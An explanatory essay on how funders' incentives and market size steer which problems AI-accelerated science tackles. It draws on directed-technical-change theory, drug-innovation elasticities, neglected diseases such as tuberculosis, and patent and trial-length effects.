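# How funders' preferences steer which problems AI-accelerated science works on

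## What it means to steer research, and the argument to be tested

Funders steer research by choosing what to pay for, which influences the problems scientists study. Economists and health-policy researchers have studied this influence for decades, mostly in medicine, where they can compare the money spent on a disease with the harm it causes. The question has become more important because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do or speed up many steps of research, from reading papers to designing molecules. This AI-accelerated science could help with almost any problem, but which problems it does help with will depend heavily on who pays for it.

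One drug for type 2 diabetes brought in more money in three months of 2026 than the world raised against tuberculosis in all of 2025. The American drug company Eli Lilly sold $10.7 billion of Mounjaro, its injection for type 2 diabetes, in the third quarter of 2026, a little under half of it in the United States, according to the Chinese finance portal 金融界's *礼来第三季度营收243.97亿美元超预期，上调全年营收指引* (2026). Tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that mainly attacks the lungs, falls hardest on low-income countries. It is the deadliest infectious disease in the world, and in 2025 it made 10.6 million people ill and killed 1.13 million, according to World Health Organization figures in CIDRAP's news report *WHO*. The same report puts the money raised worldwide against tuberculosis that year at $6.6 billion. United Nations member states had set a target of $22 billion a year by 2027. Lilly's revenue from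 all its products in the third quarter of 2026 was $24.4 billion, more than that yearly target, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026).

Both sums pay mostly for treating patients rather than for research. But companies look at sales when deciding what to develop next, and sales also supply the cash for research. In the same quarter, for example, Lilly booked about $4.2 billion for research already under way at two companies it had bought. The comparison doesn't mean that diabetes gets too much money, since the disease does great harm in poor countries as well as rich ones. But many people with diabetes have insurers or incomes that can cover Lilly's prices, and most people with tuberculosis do not. New diagnostic tests, shorter treatments and vaccine candidates for tuberculosis are still in development, much of the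 work funded by public and charitable money.

### Rate and direction, need and demand

The rate of research is how much gets done and how fast. Its direction is how scientists and funders divide their effort among problems. Suppose a world puts 95 units of effort into the diseases of the rich and 5 into the diseases of the poor, and a new tool doubles what each unit achieves. Output rises from 95 and 5 to 190 and 10. The poor are served twice as well as before, but their share is still 5%, and the gap between the two groups has grown from 90 to 180. Whether this counts as progress depends on which measure one uses, and people who disagree about AI and science are sometimes using different measures.

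Speeding up research does not determine which problems it addresses. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly, and observe that someone would still have to decide what to ask it. They also argue that even an AI with perfect knowledge of human values should not choose the questions, because the authority of those choices comes from people deliberating about them. A reader could reject this second claim, given their concession that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from those affected, and still accept the point about the oracle.

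Need is the harm a problem causes. Demand is what people or their insurers can and will pay to have it solved. Health researchers usually count need in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, where one DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The count for a disease has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Statisticians calculate years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. They calculate years lived with disability by multiplying the years people spend ill by a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death. If a reference life table gives a 30-year-old 60 more years, a death from tuberculosis at 30 adds 60 DALYs. Ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 add 2. Income is not part of the calculation, though it largely determines demand.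 Low income makes it harder for tuberculosis patients to get even existing treatments. Smith (2026), in *WHO report*, lists the costs that patients and their households face as a major barrier to diagnosis and treatment.

Demand can be low because patients are few or because they are poor. A rare disease in rich countries can still create a market if insurers will pay a very high price for each patient. Sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection spread by tsetse flies in Africa and almost always fatal without treatment, affects poor people. *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) recounts that in the late 1990s doctors were still treating it with an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. The maker of a less dangerous alternative had stopped producing it in 1995 because it was unprofitable. In June 2026 the Democratic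 Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, which cures the disease with a single dose of tablets. The French drug company Sanofi developed it with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit that runs on grants. Sleeping sickness is a neglected disease in the usual sense, one that gets little research for the harm it does because its patients offer little profit, and this cure was developed with money that didn't come from patients.

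### Who pays

Funders can support research in two ways. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for research before anyone knows the result. A pull incentive, such as a prize or a purchase guarantee, pays only if the research leads to a useful product.

Four kinds of funder matter most. The most familiar are companies seeking sales, some of which now build their business around AI. For example, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in 2026, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*.

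Foundations spend private fortunes on aims their founders or trustees choose. The Gates Foundation is by far the largest backer of product development partnerships, non-profit bodies such as the sleeping-sickness initiative that pool public, charitable and company resources to develop products for neglected diseases. Anderson reports that the foundation cut its grants to these partnerships by nearly a quarter in 2024.

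Governments fund research for health, but also for defence, industry and national prestige. Britain is the largest government backer of the same partnerships. It put $40 million into their work on neglected diseases in 2023 and 55% more in 2024, though it is now cutting its aid budget. Governments also build AI for science themselves. The largest American effort, the Genesis programme, joins 17 national laboratories with firms such as Nvidia and OpenAI. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay critical of the programme, points out that its agenda belongs to the institutions that built it and omits climate science.

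AI companies are the newcomers. According to Dogum, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved into biotechnology in 2026. Much of what AI companies bring to science is models and compute (the computing capacity needed to train and run AI systems) rather than money, and they decide how much of both goes to which use. They can also observe scientists' work unusually closely. Anthropic's economics team analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's model Claude for *How scientists use Claude* (2026).

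The four kinds of funder overlap. Isomorphic seeks sales and belongs to an AI group, and Genesis is a government programme that includes AI companies. The four kinds still differ in what they count as a good return, and the argument below depends on that difference.

### What AI does in research at the end of 2026

AI is now an ordinary part of scientific work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which studied 1,819 academics, found that reading and writing account for more than half of what the average scientist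 asks of ChatGPT. It also found that scientists exploring new directions often ask the model what to investigate, while those working up a particular question usually bring their own idea and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. More autonomous systems take on longer stretches of work. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman) describes Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses, proposes experiments and analyses data, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, which identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Each did in hours what would take a team weeks or months. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still chose Robin's problem, supplied its data and defined success.

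AI has much less effect on the physical steps. The difference depends on how quickly a researcher can find out, by experiment or by computer, that an idea is wrong. Bisht and colleagues note that in mathematics a proof checker can find an error within seconds, whereas synthesising a new material can take months and the result still needs interpreting. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is not helping as much at the laboratory bench. The hardest case is the clinical trial in medicine, which needs human volunteers and years of follow-up. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled roughly every nine years and is around $2.6 billion; a promising molecule from an AI system is only the start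 of a process that can last a decade. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) ranks checking AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders. When there are more ideas than can be tested, whoever pays for the tests has more power.

### The argument and its rival

The worry about all this comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

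1. Research goes where those who pay expect the greatest return, by their own measure.
2. Those measures give little weight to people with little money.
3. Foundations, governments and AI companies do not make up the difference.
4. AI makes research cheaper without changing who pays or what they want.

So AI-accelerated science will mostly serve problems that are already well funded.

If a funder's measure is whatever it turns out to fund, then the claim that money follows expected returns "by their own measure" is true by definition and explains nothing. The measure has to be fixed in advance, for example as profit for a company, lives saved for a health foundation, or votes and security for a government. It is then easier to argue that a company's measure neglects the poor than that a foundation's count of lives saved does. The worry about such a foundation is mainly that it may care a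 great deal about tuberculosis but have far too little to spend on it.

The claim that AI does not change who funds research needs qualifying, because AI companies became funders through AI. The argument still holds if their money and compute go to much the same problems as other funders' do, but not if they have different aims and enough resources to pursue them. A more worrying possibility, which the four premises do not require, is that the owners of the equipment used for AI research could end up with more influence over the agenda than funders have today. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a growing share of research spending is moving to computing clusters, automated laboratories and fees for proprietary systems. *The Industrialization of Research* also warns that questions outside the agenda of a large AI programme will become slower to pursue and harder to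 fund.

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, come close to making the whole argument. They expect that in a market where AI agents choose hypotheses by expected financial return, the agents would favour majority groups and the societies with the most purchasing power, much as medical research has historically put chronic illnesses of rich countries ahead of tropical diseases. Their warning applies to a market left to itself, and they propose ways to correct it.

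The conclusion is about shares, so it can be true even if people with neglected diseases gain something, as the poor did in the example where output doubled from 5 to 10.

The rival argument also assumes greedy funders. Suppose a drug for a disease of the poor could earn $200 million over its lifetime but would cost $1 billion to develop, so no company pursues it. If AI cuts the cost to $150 million, a company with the same preferences as before now has a reason to develop the drug. Cheaper research makes small markets worth serving, and since large markets already have plenty of research, the gap narrows. The same reasoning applies to funders who do not seek profit, because a foundation with a fixed budget can work on more diseases when each one costs less. *Scientific Promise* (2026), a philosophical study of which research is worth pursuing, supplies the premise that deep learning, the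 technique behind most current AI, is vastly cutting the cost of research in many fields and opening new lines of work.

Both sides can therefore agree that funders seek returns and that AI does not change what they want. They disagree about what happens when research gets cheaper, and much of that depends on which costs fall. If AI removes most of the cost of finding a molecule but trial costs stay the same, a drug that now costs $1 billion to develop might still cost $800 million, and a $200 million market would still be too small to justify it. Cheaper research also makes large markets more profitable, and the companies serving them will compete for the same laboratories and trial volunteers.

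## Why private research follows market size

An invention costs about the same to discover whether a thousand people will use it or a million, but it earns far more if a million do. Much of the theory of directed technical change rests on that fact. The theory holds that companies choose which kinds of technology to develop based on expected profit, and so on prices and market sizes. Acemoglu (1998) developed its modern form in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* to explain a puzzle about American wages. During the 1970s the supply of college-educated workers relative to other workers grew by 5.19% a year, almost twice the rate of the previous three decades. When one kind of worker becomes abundant, its pay should fall relative to others, and until 1979 graduates' extra pay did shrink. Then it recovered, and by 1987 it was slightly above its 1971 level.

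Acemoglu proposed that as the number of graduates grew, companies redirected their research towards tools that graduates use, because those tools now had more customers, and that the new tools made graduates more valuable to employers. Technology had not always favoured the educated, since the spinning jenny and the assembly line both replaced skilled workers. The theory allows for breakthroughs that come from basic science, as long as profit influences which uses companies develop them for.

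### What an inventor earns

In Acemoglu's model, skilled and unskilled workers use different machines. A company that improves a machine gets a patent, sells the machine for more than it costs to make, and keeps the market until a rival brings out a better version. If its profits and the risk of being overtaken stay constant, the patent is worth

value = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance of losing the market)

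If the interest rate is 5% and the yearly chance of losing the market is 5%, a machine that earns $100 million a year is worth $1 billion. Each extra dollar of research on a machine achieves less than the one before, so companies keep adding research until an extra dollar no longer raises their expected earnings by more than a dollar.

To see where research goes, compare the profit on the two types of machine:

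π_H / π_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

Here π_H is the profit from a machine for skilled workers and π_L is the profit from a machine for unskilled workers, assuming both machines cost the same to improve. H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and p_H and p_L are the prices of the goods they make. The exponent contains β, the share of each sector's income that goes to its workers. When β is small, production depends more on machines, and a change in the price of the goods has a larger effect on how many machines employers buy.

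The term H / L is the market-size effect, by which a larger pool of paying customers attracts more research. The price term is the price effect. Scarce goods sell at high prices, so their makers will pay more for better machines. The two effects work in opposite directions. If the number of skilled workers doubles, inventors have twice as many users to sell to, but the goods those workers make become more plentiful and cheaper. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) makes the general point that the price effect encourages inventions that help scarce resources, while the market-size effect favours abundant ones.

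Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one type of worker with the other. Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles, which doubles the market-size term. If σ is 2, so that replacement is easy, the price term falls to about 0.71 of its earlier value, and the relative profit on machines for skilled workers rises by about 41%. If σ is 0.5, the price term falls to a quarter and the relative profit halves. If σ is 1, the effects cancel. Most estimates for workers with and without a college education lie between 1 and 2, where the market-size effect is stronger. The price effect may be stronger for farmland. Japan had much less land per person than the United States, and this seems to have sped up the development and use of fertilisers, which raise the output of each acre.

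The wage figures fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it. With plausible values for the model's parameters, Acemoglu gets an 11% fall in the graduates' wage premium followed by a rise to about 2.5% above its starting level, close to the 10% fall and 2.4% rise in the data. But he concedes that these parameter choices are "inherently arbitrary", and a small change in one of them changes the result a lot. The exercise shows that redirected research could have had a large enough effect to explain the wages, but it cannot establish that it did.

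The market-size effect also depends on the inventor being able to sell to the whole market. Acemoglu considers a world in which an inventor can sell only a fixed number of machines before imitators supply the rest. A larger workforce then brings the inventor no extra sales, and only the price effect is left. The same applies to trade with poorer countries. American companies have a reason to develop tools suited to workers in those countries if they can sell the technology there, but not if weak patent protection prevents this, however many people could use the tools.

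### From machines to medicines

Medicines fit the theory well, because patients cannot replace a drug for their disease with a drug for a different one. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, divide a population into groups, each of which needs one type of drug and spends a fixed fraction of its income on it. A company with the best drug for a disease charges as much as it can without losing patients to the next best drug. Its sales then depend on its patients' total income, and the number of new drugs rises in proportion to those sales once the market is large enough.

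The model weights patients by income, whereas a health planner would weight them by the harm they suffer. Ten million patients with incomes of $1,000 a year have a combined income of $10 billion, and so do 200,000 patients with incomes of $50,000. If both groups spend the same fraction of their income on medicine and their diseases are equally hard to treat, companies in the model do the same amount of research on each disease. But if every patient loses the same amount of healthy life, the first group's disease does 50 times as much harm. Acemoglu and Linn mention the economist Michael Kremer's related argument that malaria gets too little research because the people who suffer from it cannot pay much.

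In their equations, research depends on market size and on how much a research dollar can achieve against each disease. If diseases differ enough in the second respect, scientific opportunity could matter more than sales. Only data can show how much each matters, and their figures on American drug approvals show more new drugs where markets grew. In the simplest version of their model, companies do no research on a disease if its market is too small. Companies also have little reason to prepare far in advance for a market that will grow later, because a rival could improve on their drug before the new customers arrive. This could matter for diseases of countries that are poor today but may be much richer in 20 years.

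### Two diseases, worked through

Suppose each successful drug for disease A brings in $5,000 million over its lifetime and each successful drug for disease B brings in $400 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the cost of making the drugs. The number of successes a company can expect is

n = a√R

where R is its research spending in millions of dollars and a is the productivity of research. The square root is a simple way to express the diminishing returns in Acemoglu's model: four times the spending yields twice the successes. If V is what each success earns, the company's profit is

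V × a√R − R

An extra million dollars of research raises expected sales by aV / (2√R) million. The company stops when this has fallen to one million, which gives

R = (aV/2)² and n = a²V/2

Research spending therefore grows with the square of market size. Disease A has 12.5 times the sales of disease B, so it gets about 156 times (12.5²) the research spending. Because of diminishing returns, that spending produces only 12.5 times as many successes.

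Now suppose that AI doubles the productivity of research on both diseases, from a = 0.02 to a = 0.04.

| | Disease A | Disease B | A divided by B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending before | $2,500m | $16m | 156 | $2,484m |
| Successes before | 1.00 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| Research spending after | $10,000m | $64m | 156 | $9,936m |
| Successes after | 4.00 | 0.32 | 12.5 | 3.68 |

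Patients with either disease can expect four times as many new drugs, although research has become only twice as productive at any given level of spending. The rest of the gain comes from companies spending four times as much on research in response. The ratio of successes between the diseases stays at 12.5, but the gap grows from 0.92 to 3.68, just as the gap between rich and poor grew in the earlier example of 95 and 5 units of effort.

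Extra research needs extra scientists, laboratories and trial volunteers, and companies may not find four times as many. If total spending stays at $2,516 million, companies still divide it in the same ratio, 156 to 1, but successes double instead of quadrupling.

This result depends, among other things, on AI helping equally with both diseases. Successes grow with the square of a, so a difference in how much AI helps has a large effect. If productivity doubled for disease A and did not change for disease B, the ratio of successes would rise from 12.5 to 50. If it doubled for A and tripled for B, the ratio would fall to about 5.6.

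The example also assumes that a drug has no fixed cost. Spending $16 million gives an 8% chance of a drug for disease B, and spending less would give a smaller chance. Real drugs do have fixed costs, and the rival argument, that cheaper research makes small markets worth serving, depends on them.

Another simplification in the example is that the fourth drug for disease A earns as much as the first. If new drugs took sales from one another, companies would stop developing them sooner, and the gap would widen less.

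### When past research makes further research cheaper

Research can be more productive on one disease than another because of what scientists already know. Someone who starts work on a well-studied disease finds tested methods, animal models, trained colleagues and earlier results to build on. Economists call it path dependence when past research in a field makes further research there more productive. If disease A's longer history raised the productivity of its research by 20%, its lead in successes would grow from 12.5 times to 18 times, with no change in either market.

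In the theory of directed technical change, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures the strength of this effect. At δ = 0, a field's own past research gives it no special advantage. In the long run, the technology of skilled workers relative to that of unskilled workers is then proportional to

(H / L)^((σ − 1) / (1 − δσ))

Suppose σ = 1.5 and the relative number of skilled workers doubles. Their relative technology improves by a factor of about 1.4 if δ = 0, and about 2.4 if δ = 0.4, because each advance then makes the next one easier. If δ is greater than 1/σ, about 0.67 here, no stable balance exists. The field that is ahead attracts more and more of the research, and eventually only one field advances.

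So a temporary cause, such as a decade of generous funding, could skew research long after it ended. How much this matters in medicine is uncertain. Acemoglu later used counts of medical articles on 279 diseases to estimate δ at between 0 and 0.07, which is small. But article counts are a rough measure of progress and may miss the advantage of having good animal models or experienced trial centres.

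### Private and social direction

Suppose the two diseases in the example cause equal harm, each success saves the same number of DALYs, and disease B earns less only because its patients are poor. Someone who had the same $2,516 million and wanted to save as many DALYs as possible would split it equally. Each disease would get $1,258 million and about 0.71 successes, for a total of 1.42, compared with 1.08 under the companies' division. The equal split saves almost a third more healthy life because the last dollars companies spend on disease A would achieve much more if spent on disease B.

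Whether the market has failed here depends on how one values a cure. If a cure is worth what patients will pay for it, a drug for disease A is worth 12.5 times as much as a drug for disease B, and the companies have divided the money correctly. But they have spent far too little on disease B if a cure is worth the healthy life it saves. The choice between these measures is not purely an economic question, and it accounts for much of the disagreement about neglected diseases.

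Markets can also steer research toward the wrong problems even when the standard is what people are willing to pay. Acemoglu later extended the model to study when this happens, focusing on two causes that economists can measure.

Market size leaves out harm and benefit to people who take no part in the sale. A company that improves petrol engines does not pay for the damage from the carbon they emit, so it has too much reason to improve them. A vaccine also protects people who never bought it, and its maker earns nothing from protecting them.

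Markups, the amount by which prices exceed the cost of production, also affect what inventors work on. Acemoglu compared companies that mostly sell prevention, such as vaccines and diagnostic tests, with companies that mostly sell treatment for people who are already ill. The estimated markup was 46% for prevention and 170% for treatment, so profit makes up about 32% of the price of prevention and 63% of the price of treatment. Inventors therefore keep about twice as much of each dollar spent on treatment, even though a dollar spent on either reflects the same willingness to pay, and they work too much on treatment as a result. After allowing for substitution between the two and for path dependence, Acemoglu estimates that the best ratio of treatment to prevention technology is a little under half of what the market produces.

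That figure is rough, because company accounts do not separate one product's costs from another's, and sorting whole companies into prevention and treatment hides a lot of variety. A separate comparison of 71 new medical technologies also favors prevention, with the preventive ones giving about 60% more healthy life per dollar. Neither calculation includes the problem of disease B, because the model treats society as a single household, with no rich or poor patients. Acemoglu lists inequality, fashions among researchers and a lack of variety in what they try as further reasons why the market may steer research in the wrong direction, but does not quantify them.

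### The objection that planners choose badly too

Even when a market allocates research badly, government officials may do worse. Governments have often backed technologies that failed, and lobbying by the industries they support can sway them. They must also persuade researchers to leave their own questions for someone else's, which involves what Foray, in *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality*, calls directional adjustment costs. Researchers' training limits what they can usefully work on, and good ideas in a neglected field may be scarce at first.

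In the early 2000s, the American education department wanted the share of randomised trials among studies of cause and effect in education to rise from under 5% to 75% within three years. Few education researchers had the skills to run such trials, so few applied, and the department had to turn to contract research firms and people from public health. Foray also cites Myers, who found that calls for proposals on set topics from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) do draw scientists to those topics, but only for a substantial amount of money.

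Freedom seems to help research. Azoulay and colleagues compared NIH grant holders, who had to meet predefined goals, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that let them choose their own goals. The scientists with more freedom produced high-impact articles at a higher rate. This is evidence against detailed control by funders, but a high-impact article is not a useful treatment for a neglected disease, and scientists who choose freely may never work on one.

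Foray also describes a more encouraging case. When the NIH budget began growing quickly at the end of the 1990s, new people entered malaria research, and those who arrived during or just after the increase were significantly more productive than those who had arrived just before it. Funding can therefore change the direction of research by attracting newcomers, which avoids much of the cost of getting established scientists to switch fields.

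Acemoglu accepts that governments are poor at picking winners, so he concentrates on distortions that officials can correct without picking them. An official who knows that prevention earns companies too little, or that carbon emissions do damage, can change what companies earn and let them choose the projects. This avoids some of the problems that Foray describes, but someone still has to estimate the size of the distortion, and companies will lobby over the estimate.

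In the two-disease example, a planner could save more healthy life than the companies do without finding the best split. With $2,516 million to spend and equal harm from both diseases, the companies give disease B 0.6% of the money, and any share between 1% and 99% would save more. This assumes that directing research doesn't make it less productive. If steering scientists towards disease B made all the research about a quarter less productive, even the best split would save no more healthy life than the companies' split.

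## How strongly drug research responds to markets

The companies in the two-disease example divide their research strictly by expected sales. Real companies seem to do something similar, and obesity is the clearest recent case. The number of anti-obesity drugs in development rose from 450 in January 2025 to 588 in January 2026, according to Citeline's yearly count of the industry's pipeline, *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (2026). Citeline attributes the rise to the success of Mounjaro and its rival Wegovy. Obesity has also overtaken cancer as the largest contributor to the value of drugs in late-stage development, according to Deloitte figures in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Obesity drugs replace oncology as highest value area for drug development* (2026).

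Obesity research is weak evidence of how drug research responds to markets, though, because Mounjaro and Wegovy showed both that millions of people would pay for such a drug and that this kind of molecule works. A company that cared only about scientific opportunity would have moved into obesity too. To separate the two motives, economists look for changes in the number or wealth of customers that have nothing to do with science.

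### Ageing customers and two very different estimates

Acemoglu and Linn used the American baby boom to measure how drug development responds to market size. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use, and drug research had not caused these changes. They estimated each drug category's potential market from the size and income of each age group and how much each group uses that category, then compared these markets with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1% increase in a category's potential market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs.

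Economists call this ratio an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Acemoglu and Linn estimate an elasticity of 5, although in their own model the number of new drugs rises in proportion to the market, which implies an elasticity of 1. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, estimates about 0.25 from sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. It defines a disease's market as what patients, insurers and governments would spend on treating it during a drug's patent life.

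These numbers differ greatly. The table gives the factor by which the number of new drugs grows if each elasticity holds at every scale. The last column is the ratio of sales between disease A and disease B in the earlier example.

| Elasticity | Market 10% larger | Market doubled | Market 12.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 32 | about 305,000 |

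An elasticity of 5 cannot hold for large differences between markets. At best, it describes how companies responded to small changes over a few decades. It is less clear why the estimate was so high, but three differences between the studies probably matter.

The estimates may differ partly because the researchers counted different drugs. Acemoglu and Linn counted new non-generic drugs, which include new versions of old molecules that are relatively cheap to bring to market. Dubois and colleagues counted only new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient is new. This can't be the whole explanation, because the published version of Acemoglu and Linn's paper also reports a large effect on new molecular entities.

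Another reason the estimates differ is that the studies measured the market differently. A measure based on age and income captures only part of market growth. Between 1970 and 2000, insurance for prescription drugs also spread and prices rose. If the categories with ageing customers gained most from these changes, a 1% rise in the measured market went along with a much larger rise in actual sales, and the method would overstate how strongly research responds to market size. Dubois and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring spending itself. But a good new drug enlarges its own market, so they had to predict spending from things that a new drug does not affect.

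The third difference is that Dubois and colleagues studied a later period, when regulatory approval cost more and companies had already made many of the easier discoveries, so each extra dollar of sales may have supported less innovation.

The lower figure is easier to believe. In the published 2015 version of their paper, Dubois and colleagues put the elasticity at 0.23 and calculated that one more new chemical entity requires about $2.5 billion in additional revenue. That is close to the average cost of developing an approved drug, $2.6 billion, as one would expect if companies keep developing drugs until the last one only just covers its cost.

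The argument's first premise, that research goes where funders expect the greatest return, is right about the direction of drug companies' response to markets, but the strength of that response is uncertain. If the elasticity is 0.25, disease A gets about twice as many drugs as disease B rather than 12.5 times as many, and new drugs are spread much more evenly among diseases than sales are. This helps diseases with modest markets. We can infer little from it about diseases with almost no market, because the estimate comes from diseases on which people already spend money, and a company that cannot recover the fixed cost of a trial will run no trial rather than a proportionally smaller one.

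The drugs now in development fit this pattern, and companies seem much less deterred by a disease being rare than by its patients being poor. Citeline counts 7,618 drugs in development for at least one rare disease, a third of the total, and nine of the 25 diseases with the most drugs are rare cancers. This is partly because companies can charge high prices for such drugs and governments give them extra years without competition. Companies are developing 113 drugs against parasites, which mostly harm people in poor countries, and they added more anti-obesity drugs than that in 2025 alone.

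### Which stage of research responds

Government policy can also enlarge markets without changing the science. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* studied American policies that increased the use of existing vaccines. These included, according to Healthcare Economist's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Vaccine Policy on R&D*, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and a 1993 decision about which vaccinations Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, would cover. Finkelstein compared the diseases these policies affected with similar diseases they did not, and found that the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines.

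In an earlier working paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, Finkelstein found that each extra dollar of yearly revenue from a vaccine went with 5 to 6 cents of extra investment in developing new ones. The whole response appeared in clinical trials. Finkelstein could detect none in preclinical tests or patent filings, where work on fundamentally new technology would appear. This suggests that companies responded to larger markets by testing vaccine candidates that already existed. Finkelstein judges the extra research wasteful for several diseases, though on a small scale, but in one case the new vaccines brought more benefit than giving more people the old one.

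In 2006 Medicare began to cover prescription drugs under a programme called Part D, which suddenly enlarged the market for older people's medicines. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013) counted the drugs entering each phase of development and compared classes that sell mostly to older people with classes that do not. They found significantly more research in the classes with a larger share of Medicare patients. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* compares pharmaceutical innovation with innovation in other industries, and attributes a rise in the period from 2004 to 2007 to the same programme. This is weaker evidence, because the estimate for 2002 to 2005 is indistinguishable from zero and the financial crisis makes the later periods impossible to interpret.

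In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins used Medicare Part D to test whether a bigger market also attracts more of the basic biomedical research that new drugs eventually depend on. They found no causal effect in the ten years after the programme began. They point out that scientific discoveries could therefore become disconnected from what patients later demand.

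These results are compatible if markets strongly influence the late, expensive stages, where companies test existing candidates, but only weakly influence the science that produces those candidates. Public and charitable funders pay for much of that early science, so their choices limit what companies can develop later. Even if AI produces more candidates for every disease, markets may still determine which ones are tested in people.

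### Patents and the length of trials

Expected profit depends on the number of patients, their incomes, and how long a company can keep imitators out.

In Acemoglu's theory, customers in poor countries attract no research if weak patents stop the inventor from selling to them. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property made it possible to test this, because it required member countries to grant patents on medicines from 1995, with later deadlines for poorer members. In *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*, Kyle and McGahan (2012) compared clinical trials across diseases as the countries where each disease is common adopted patents. Research on a disease increased when rich countries where it is common adopted patents, but not when developing countries did. Kyle and McGahan conclude that some other way of paying for research may work better for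 diseases found mainly in the poorest countries.

A patent lets its owner charge high prices, which is worth little if patients cannot pay them. The natural reading of the result is therefore that lack of money was a greater obstacle than lack of patents. But the study may have been too early to detect a slow response, because drug companies plan a decade ahead and India, for instance, introduced patents on medicines only in 2005. Even so, poorer countries had far smaller drug markets than rich ones throughout, so the incentive was small and any delayed response would be small too.

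Within rich countries, patents also steer research toward patients whose treatments can be tested quickly. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they begin trials, so a long trial uses up the time in which they can sell without competition. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), a study of this effect in cancer research, describes two prostate cancer trials. The first, in patients whose cancer had spread, took about three years to show whether treatment helped them live longer. The second, in patients with early cancer, took 18 years because most of them survived for a long time anyway. A patent filed at the start of the second trial would have had two years left at the end, or up to seven with the extension that American law allows. A company paid for the first trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute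 paid for the second.

Budish, Roin and Williams found that, across many cancers, companies ran more trials on patients who were expected to die soon, even though treating cancer early, or preventing it, might save more years of life. Patients with early and late cancer probably differ in other ways that matter to researchers, so they also looked at blood cancers, where regulators have long accepted earlier signs of success, such as blood counts, in place of survival. For these cancers, companies did much more research on patients with a long life expectancy. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias toward patients expected to die soon.

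Differences in how much harm diseases do and in patients' ability to pay do not explain the bias against diseases that need long trials, since the neglected patients were insured and often numerous. AI does not obviously reduce this bias. If AI shortens the search for a molecule from four years to one but the trial still takes 18 years, a drug for the disease is still a poor investment.

### What AI-discovered drugs aim at

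Companies have now taken enough AI-discovered drugs into trials for a rough comparison with the rest of the industry. Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues counted 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025 (*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology). IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy for the drug industry, reports in *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* that 60 of these had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and 8 had completed Phase 2, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works. It also reports that no AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval by mid-2026.

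The best figure for cancer's share is older and comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024). They reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. About half of those in Phase 1 and Phase 2 were for cancer, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of their paper. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of AI in kidney disease, gives the same share and notes that independent data on the largest AI companies agree.

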